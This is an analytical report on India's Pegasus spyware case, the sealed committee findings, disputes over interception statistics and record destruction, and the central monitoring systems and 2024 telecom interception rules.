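Several news outlets overstated the finding. The Tribune reported that the committee had "concluded that the Israeli spyware was not found" in the 29 phones, but the judges' quotation directly below does not go that far. Mishra, in *Malware found in 5 phones, not established if it's Pegasus spyware*, kept to what the judges had said. The difference matters most for the five phones with malware, because "no Pegasus found" implies that the malware was something else, while "cannot be said to be Pegasus" leaves open that it was Pegasus and that the committee lacked the evidence to prove it.

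The committee may have found nothing on the other 24 phones because nobody had attacked them, or because the traces had gone. The 29 phones were also a small sample, given that the leaked list had more than 1,000 Indian numbers. In 2025 the government told the Court it was unclear whether everyone the committee had asked for a phone had handed one over, Asianet Newsable reported. If some of the likeliest victims did not hand over their phones, a negative result would mean even less.

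Ravi Shankar Prasad, the former IT minister, asked whether the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi would now apologise. Gandhi said the government, by not cooperating, had accepted that it had something to hide. The finding does not vindicate the government, which had withheld the information that might have settled the matter. But refusing to answer is not an admission either, since a government might also do so to protect lawful operations.

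The report is hard to reconcile with Amnesty's results. Amnesty International's *India*, published in December 2023, states that the committee examined Varadarajan's devices, and Amnesty had said it could "conclusively confirm" that someone infected his phone in 2018. The committee may have missed the traces that Amnesty found, or found them and thought them insufficient. It had asked Amnesty for a method that could identify Pegasus "with certainty", which suggests a demanding standard of proof. The committee may instead have tested a different handset.

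The sealed report probably contains what an outside expert would need to choose between these explanations. If the images in its first part are full copies of the phones' data, another laboratory could repeat the tests. Without them, nobody can check whether the committee's caution was justified or whether the claim that the phones were free of Pegasus is true. Open Magazine's *The Return of Pegasus* (2025) suggests that the committee never investigated the malware's nature or origin, but nobody can confirm that either while the report stays sealed.

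### The recommendations

The recommendations are known only from what the judges said at the hearing and from press reports. The Leaflet attributes three general recommendations to Raveendran: changing surveillance law, protecting privacy better and improving the nation's cyber security. The Tribune gives a longer list but does not separate his recommendations from the technical committee's. Its list also includes creating a special agency to investigate cyber attacks, prosecuting private bodies for illegal surveillance, and giving citizens a way to complain if they suspect spyware on their devices.

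These proposals largely follow the topics the Court had asked for advice on. Neither outlet mentions IFF's main demand, that a judge should approve each interception. Raveendran might have recommended this, rejected it or not addressed it, and each would matter to IFF's challenge to Section 69. Whichever side he agreed with could usefully cite him, as a retired Supreme Court judge who had spent nine months on the subject.

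### The sealed cover

Ramana said in court that Raveendran's report would go on the Court's website. He said the technical committee's report would be published in redacted form, because the committee had asked the judges not to disclose some personal data. Kapil Sibal and Vrinda Grover, lawyers for some of the petitioners, asked for copies, saying their clients had a right to know what kind of malware the committee had found.

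The written order conflicted with what Ramana had said aloud, as The Wire noted. It recorded that the judges had read out portions of the reports and resealed them, and that the Court's Secretary General would keep them and produce them when the Court required. The passage of the order that The Wire quotes gives no reason for the change. Inc42's *Pegasus Row* described the sealing as a decision "for the time being".

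An image of a phone can contain much of its owner's private life. That was a good reason to redact the technical report, but not to keep owners from seeing the results for their own phones or to seal Raveendran's advice on legislation. In *Sealed cover justice*, Mohananey places the Pegasus reports among other secrecy disputes before the Court, including those over the Rafale fighter jet purchase and the Adani business group.

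### New evidence, 2022 to 2025

The judges had adjourned the case for four weeks, but the gap between hearings lasted much longer. During that gap, in October 2022, the Organised Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reported on trade records of a shipment from NSO to India's Intelligence Bureau in April 2017. The hardware matched the description of equipment used to run Pegasus. Amnesty added that the earliest Pegasus attacks it had identified in India took place in early July 2017, less than three months after the shipment.

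This is the most direct public evidence that the government bought Pegasus, but the description of a shipment does not prove what the agency installed on the hardware or connect the agency to any particular phone.

Amnesty saw signs of new Pegasus activity in India in June 2023. That October, Apple warned some iPhone users around the world that "state-sponsored attackers" might be targeting them. More than 20 Indian journalists and opposition politicians reportedly received the warning. Amnesty examined the phones of two of the journalists.

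On 23 August 2023, someone sent a zero-click attack through iMessage to the iPhone of Anand Mangnale, OCCRP's South Asia editor, who was working on a story about alleged stock manipulation by a large Indian conglomerate. The phone was vulnerable even though it had the latest available version of Apple's software. Varadarajan's phone was attacked again on 16 October. Both phones contained the same attacker's email address, so Amnesty concluded that the same customer was responsible.

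Amnesty could not tell whether Mangnale's phone had been compromised and found no sign that Varadarajan's had. But the attempted attacks show that a Pegasus customer was still targeting Indian journalists a year after the Supreme Court had sealed the committee's report. NSO replied that it could not see whom its customers targeted. Amnesty called for the committee's findings to be released immediately.

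WhatsApp's lawsuit in California produced the other main body of evidence. In December 2024 a US district court held NSO liable for the 2019 attack. According to Open Magazine, WhatsApp's breakdown by country covers 1,223 people, including 456 in Mexico and 100 in India, the second-highest number. IFF had earlier put the number of Indian targets at 121. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it punitive damages. In October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users.

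The judgment does little to show who was responsible in India, because the case was about NSO's liability, not its customers'. The 2019 attack is also separate from the malware the committee found on five phones.

### The hearings of 2025

The case returned to the Supreme Court on 7 March 2025 before Justices Surya Kant and N. Kotiswar Singh. The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, asked for an adjournment because the case had come up after a long time, PTI reported. The judges postponed the hearing to 22 April and then to 29 April. On 22 April, Shyam Divan, counsel for one of the petitioners, pressed for the release of the sealed reports, according to The Law Advice's *Supreme Court to Hear Pegasus Surveillance Case on April 29* (2025).

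On 29 April Justice Kant, who had been on the bench that opened the reports in 2022, asked what was left of the case now that the committee had reported. Sibal, appearing for Guha Thakurta, said that the American judgment was new evidence that hacking had taken place in India. He asked the Court to give the people concerned redacted copies of the parts of the report about them. Divan wanted the whole report published and said he had substantial proof that the state had used spyware on its own citizens. Mehta objected that disclosure would put national sovereignty at risk and that the Court should not allow a "roving enquiry".

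Justice Kant refused to publish anything that touched on national security. "We are not going to disclose a word," he said, according to Verdictum's *What Is Wrong If Country Is Using Spyware?*, though he was willing to examine the parts about affected individuals. He also said that the report was lying sealed and that even he did not recollect it. His refusal is difficult to defend because he ruled out publication without having the contents fresh in mind, when in 2021 the Court had required the government to explain on affidavit what harm disclosure would do. The timing may have influenced him. A week earlier gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and NDTV's *Situation We're Facing* (2025) read his call for caution in the present situation as a reference to that attack.

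Dinesh Dwivedi, for other petitioners, said the basic question was whether the government had the spyware, because if it did, nothing prevented the government from using it even now. Justice Kant replied that there was nothing wrong with a country having spyware, and that what mattered was "against whom" it was used. He added that the Constitution protected a private individual's privacy, and that the Court could look into any such person's complaint. Mehta said that terrorists could not claim a right to privacy.

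The petitioners' complaint was about how someone comes to be classed as a terrorist before spyware is put on their phone, and who checks that decision. The judge's remarks did not address that complaint, or the question the Court had put to the committee in 2021 of what law would allow an agency to use Pegasus at all. Rupesh Kumar Singh and Ipsa Shatakshi, the couple whom IFF helped to petition the Court, had argued that no law does, whoever the target is. Their argument remains open because an oral remark does not decide the point.

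Justice Kant proposed that people who feared they were victims could ask the Court whether the report named them and get a yes or no. He told the petitioners to supply names by the next hearing. His proposal would be quicker than a fight over redactions and would protect other people's data, but it would tell applicants very little. The committee tested only 29 phones, so for almost everyone on the leaked list, a "no" would mean only that the committee had not tested their phone. Even an owner of one of the five infected phones would learn from a "yes" only that it had some malware on it, unless the judges explained what the committee had found. Sibal's proposal was better in this respect, because an owner who had the relevant pages could show them to another expert.

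The judges allowed the petitioners to file the American judgment and adjourned the case to 30 July 2025. No known report describes a hearing on that date or since. In August 2026, Supreme Court Observer still listed the case as pending with no next hearing date, but it had not updated the entry since 16 July 2025. Justice Kant has since become Chief Justice and can now decide which judges hear the case and when.

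## Interception statistics, central monitoring systems and the new telecom rules, 2018 to 2026

While the Pegasus petitioners were asking about particular phones, IFF was trying to find out from the Home Ministry how many interception orders it issues, which is much less sensitive information.

### Six requests for totals

Apar Gupta filed six RTI requests on 28 December 2018, eight days after the ministry named the ten agencies that could use Section 69. The Central Information Commission's *Apar Gupta vs Ministry Of Home Affairs* (2021) lists his questions, which covered 1 January 2016 to 27 December 2018. He asked how many orders the ministry had issued under Section 69, how many agency requests it had received and how many it had turned down. He also asked how often joint secretaries had signed in place of the Home Secretary, how often agencies had used the emergency route, and when and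 for how long the review committee had met.

This information would show whether the safeguards work, since a ministry that almost never refuses a request, or a committee that meets for half an hour, provides little oversight. It would not identify any target.

On 25 January 2019 the ministry refused all six requests in a single reply. It cited RTI Act exemptions for national security, risks to people's safety or to confidential sources, and harm to investigations. Gupta writes in *TOP SECRET* that Venkatesh Nayak, a transparency campaigner, received a similar refusal. A more senior ministry official rejected Gupta's first appeal in March. He then went to the Central Information Commission (CIC), which hears final administrative appeals, and waited two years for a hearing.

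At the hearing on 17 May 2021, his counsel, Vrinda Bhandari, pointed out that the government had released similar figures before, including to Parliament. Under the RTI Act, the government cannot withhold from a citizen what it could not withhold from Parliament. The ministry's representative said interception concerned the country's safety. He added that the ministry kept minimal data on such classified work and regularly destroyed it, and that his division did not maintain the information.

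The Chief Information Commissioner, Y.K. Sinha, wrote the next day that Gupta had asked for no personal details, so the figures could not endanger anyone, and that the ministry had not connected any of its three exemptions to the facts. IFF later described this as a ruling that no exemption applied, which slightly overstates the decision. Sinha did not order the ministry to release anything, but sent the case back to its appellate official for a properly reasoned decision.

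### Destroyed, or never kept

The appellate official decided on 24 June 2021 that the information was unavailable, accepting that the ministry destroyed its records every six months. IFF appealed to the CIC again in August, got no hearing date, and went to the Delhi High Court in November. It argued that a public body may not destroy records while an appeal for access to them is pending, and asked the court to make the ministry preserve what it still had. On 2 December, IFF reported, Justice Yashwant Varma gave the CIC eight weeks to decide.

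In its second decision, which IFF summarised on 4 February 2022, the CIC rebuked the ministry's information officer for changing his position so late but accepted that the ministry did not hold the information. It accepted this without sworn evidence and, in the same order, asked for an affidavit to confirm it. According to Malhotra in *Delhi HC issues notice on writ petition seeking extent of e-surveillance*, the ministry's affidavit then repeated the commission's own finding.

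The ministry's representative gave all three explanations at the 2021 hearing, although IFF presents them as successive excuses. Only the first had appeared in the original refusal. The ministry's claims that it destroyed the data and that it never maintained any are compatible if it kept individual orders for a while but never counted them. In that case, an official could have counted the orders still on file when Gupta asked. His requests covered the period up to the day before he filed them, so under a six-month rule the ministry should have had at least the most recent orders, and in January 2019 it did not say that they were gone.

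IFF returned to the High Court on 28 March 2022. A week later its senior counsel, Trideep Pais, showed Justice Varma the ministry's operating procedure for storing and destroying interception records, and the judge told the government's lawyers to get their client's response to it. The government filed its response on 20 March 2023, repeating its earlier position. Justice Pratibha Singh issued notice the next day and scheduled final arguments for September.

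Rediff's *Lawful surveillance data destroyed every 6 months, govt tells HC* (2023) gives the ministry's fullest defence. The ministry said it kept as few interception records as possible because they are highly classified. It said it had no functional need for statistics and destroyed the records every six months, once the review committee had examined the orders. It argued that Gupta was therefore "unreasonable" to expect two years of records.

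The ministry is right about the oldest material, since by December 2018 it should already have destroyed most records from 2016 and 2017. Destroying transcripts also protects privacy, because they may contain the conversations of people who did nothing wrong, but that reason does not apply to a monthly total. The ministry also told the court that agencies report to the Home Secretary's office every month on the results of their authorised interceptions. The office could easily keep a count from these reports, and it is hard to see how the ministry could supervise the system without one.

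The next hearing was due on 16 October 2023. There has been no known ruling since.

### What the older figures imply

Two official figures for phone interception under the Telegraph Act, not Section 69, predate the dispute. In May 2014 the ministry told Shagun Belwal of SFLC.in, a digital rights group in Delhi, that the central government issued an average of 7,500 to 9,000 orders a month. In March 2015 Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the communications minister, told Parliament that the Union Home Secretary issued about 5,000 a month. It is unclear why the second figure is so much lower.

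The calculation below assumes that the review committee meets for one eight-hour day every two months and looks at every order. It also assumes that the Home Secretary works 22 eight-hour days a month, signs every order personally and does nothing else.

| Orders a month | Orders per committee meeting | Committee's time per order | Home Secretary's time per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.9 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
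| 7,500 | 15,000 | 1.9 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| 9,000 | 18,000 | 1.6 seconds | 1.2 minutes |

Some of these assumptions may be too harsh, since the committee could meet more often, staff could pick out the doubtful cases, and several orders might concern the same suspect. But even at the lowest figure, spending five minutes on each order would take the committee 104 full days in every two months. Its members include the Cabinet Secretary, who has many other duties. PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* notes that the same committee also reviews orders to block websites. A government-appointed expert committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna called the review committee's task "unrealistic".

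The Home Secretary's column is more worrying, because the secretary's approval is the only one before an interception begins. The secretary is supposed to check that the agency has no other reasonable way to get the information, and nobody can do that properly in two minutes. In practice subordinates must do most of the checking. The figures do not prove that officials approve every request. That would require the number of refusals, which Gupta had asked for.

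### CMS, NATGRID and NETRA

Traditionally, an agency took its interception order to a phone company, whose staff set up the tap. The Central Monitoring System (CMS) lets agencies set up taps electronically and centrally. In a 2015 Lok Sabha answer, *Centralised Monitoring System*, Prasad said the system would "automate the process of lawful interception" of mobile phones, landlines and the internet. The Centre for Development of Telematics, a government body, was to build it on a budget of 4 billion rupees.

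The government says that CMS changes only the method of interception, and that each interception still needs an order under the same laws. Automation could help if the software made it impossible to start a tap without a valid order and kept a log that nobody could alter. But it can also remove the phone company from the process. Investigators in the PUCL case had found unauthorised taps through a phone company's records, which were separate from the agencies' own files.

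The National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID) lets agencies search records that other bodies already hold, but it does not intercept calls. Telangana Today's *SC seeks Centre’s stand on plea for transfer of PIL against NETRA* (2023), citing a court petition, lists these records as tax and bank details, card transactions, visa and immigration records, and rail and air itineraries. Unlike a phone tap, which collects only what a suspect says after it starts, a database search can cover years of a person's past. Investigators could already ask a bank or an airline for its records, but combining them makes it easier to profile someone whom nobody yet suspects.

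CMS and NATGRID also differ in their legal basis. CMS carries out orders that a statute provides for, so the argument is mostly about whether the safeguards are adequate. NATGRID has no statute of its own, and the first requirement of the proportionality test is a basis in law. The government could rely on Section 69, which covers stored information, but then each search should need an order.

A third system, Network Traffic Analysis (NETRA), came from a defence research laboratory. According to the petition, it scans emails, social media posts and blogs for words such as "attack" and "bomb". NETRA is the hardest of the three to fit into a law built around individual orders, because it has to scan everybody's messages to find the few that contain those words.

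### The suit against the three systems

The Centre for Public Interest Litigation (CPIL) and SFLC.in, not IFF, filed the petition. They asked the Delhi High Court in 2020 to stop all three systems permanently and to set up an independent judicial or parliamentary body to issue and review interception orders. Their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, argued that the systems carry out general surveillance when the law permits only case-by-case interception, and that the government had not chosen the least intrusive method, which *Puttaswamy* requires.

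According to SFLC.in's log of the hearings, Bhushan told the judges in January 2023 that an internet providers' association had said all internet traffic goes through CMS. If that is correct, the government has the means to monitor everyone, though this does not necessarily mean that officials look at everything. The petition also claims that CMS intercepts WhatsApp messages, but these are encrypted, and access to the network would not by itself let an agency read them.

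The government was slow to answer. Bhushan said it had filed an affidavit, withdrawn it, and filed another with much the same content, which did not properly address the petition. In August 2021 the judges told three ministries to file detailed replies. They repeated the instruction in September, gave the ministries a "last opportunity" in January 2022, and a year later allowed another six weeks.

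In April 2023 the government gave the judges copies of two petitions already before the Supreme Court, from PUCL and the politician Mahua Moitra, and said they were similar to the case brought by CPIL and SFLC.in. They overlap only in part. PUCL and Moitra challenge the legal powers and the list of ten agencies, while CPIL and SFLC.in challenge the surveillance systems, so a court could uphold Section 69 and still find that NATGRID lacks a legal basis.

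The High Court judges nevertheless suggested that the Supreme Court should hear the cases together, and CPIL and SFLC.in asked for a transfer. The Supreme Court sought the government's response on 10 October 2023 and listed the request for 10 November. No later decision is known. A transfer would let one court consider the surveillance powers and the monitoring systems together, but it would group the suit with petitions that had made little visible progress since 2019.

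### The 2024 interception rules

Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act in December 2023 to replace the Telegraph Act. The new Act still requires a public emergency or a public safety interest for interception. On 6 December 2024 the government replaced Rule 419A with new interception rules, which TaxGuru reprints in full. The table compares them with the text of Rule 419A on the Centre for Internet & Society's website. The 2009 Rules still govern Section 69 orders.

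| | Rule 419A | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Home Secretary, or a joint secretary in unavoidable circumstances | Same |
| Alternatives | Official must first consider other reasonable means | Same |
| Duration | 60 days, renewable up to 180 | Same, but counted from a date set in the order, not the date of issue |
| Emergency route | "Emergent cases" in remote areas or for operational reasons | Remote areas or operational reasons; the word "emergent" is gone |
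| No confirmation within seven working days | Interception stops | Interception stops, nobody may use the material, and the agency destroys it within two working days |
| Who receives the order | Phone company | Phone company or the telecom department |
| Review | Three senior civil servants, at least every two months | Same officials, every two months |
| Destruction of records | Every six months, unless needed for "functional requirements" | Same, with a further exception for court directions; the review committee must destroy its records too |
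| Testing of interception systems | No exemption | Exempt from the rules if the telecom department directs the test in writing |

The clearest improvement is in the emergency route. If the Home Secretary never approves the tap, the agency can no longer keep the recordings, and prosecutors cannot use them in court. However, only orders that the secretary issues or confirms go to the review committee, so if an agency head misuses the emergency route and the secretary declines to confirm the order, the committee may never find out.

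An agency can now send its interception order to an officer of the telecom department, who acts on it and reports back every fortnight. This suits a centralised system like CMS. It also means that an interception can run from start to finish without anyone outside the government seeing the order.

The testing exemption is poorly drafted. Engineers need to test equipment, but the rules don't limit them to dummy calls. If they tested on real conversations, the committee would have no interception order to review.

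The rules on destroying records now make an exception for court directions, which would help someone in Gupta's position if a judge acted in time. Otherwise they preserve the problem he faced and extend it to the committee's own files. PRS Legislative Research, an independent institute that analyses legislation, made this criticism of the August 2024 draft, pointing out that in 1996 the Supreme Court required officials to destroy copies of intercepted messages but not the records of the orders.

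PRS also weakened the case for leaving review to civil servants. The Supreme Court drew on British law when it accepted that arrangement in *PUCL*, but Britain has since changed its law to require a judicial commissioner's approval. PRS also noted an inconsistency. The draft rules on internet shutdowns required the Home Secretary to confirm a joint secretary's order within 24 hours, but there was no such requirement for interception.

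The Hindu (2025) reported that others had asked for independent oversight during the consultation and that the telecom department ignored them. The department did accept a request for secure communications between phone companies and the government.

IFF raised its own objections in July 2025, when the department proposed amendments to the interception rules and to separate rules on telecom cyber security. Business Today's *IFF flags privacy fears over draft surveillance rules* (2025) reports IFF's complaints that officials would still be reviewing their own colleagues' decisions, and that the government could collect people's data or disconnect their phones without telling them. IFF asked for judicial and independent oversight, with former judges chairing the review committees, and for notice to the people affected. Review by a retired judge after an order is issued would be a weaker safeguard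 than the prior approval by a judge that IFF demanded in its 2019 petition, though easier for a government to accept. A new chair would also not give the committees more time to review thousands of orders a month.

### Phones in police custody

The interception rules do not cover police copying the contents of a seized phone with forensic software. India has no dedicated law on how police extract, keep and handle that data, according to Mithun MK's *Can the Indian gov crack your phone?*. On 7 November 2026, IFF reported that Home Minister Amit Shah had approved an exemption from the government's "Make in India" buying rules so that the National Investigation Agency could buy phone-extraction software from the Israeli company Cellebrite. The three-year licence cost just under 50 million rupees.

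Five companies bid for the contract, so the purchase was neither secret nor uncompetitive. IFF had seen a letter recording Shah's approval but not the approval note itself. Al Jazeera also reported that waivers had allowed forensic institutions to buy at least 422 foreign items, according to bdnews24's *India waives procurement rules to allow Israeli phone-hacking tech purchases* (2026). States governed by the opposition Congress party have also bought similar tools.

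The procurement papers do not show whose phones the police have accessed. Even if the High Court made the ministry publish every figure Gupta asked for, those totals would cover only orders under Section 69. They would not include phones that police seized and copied without such an order.
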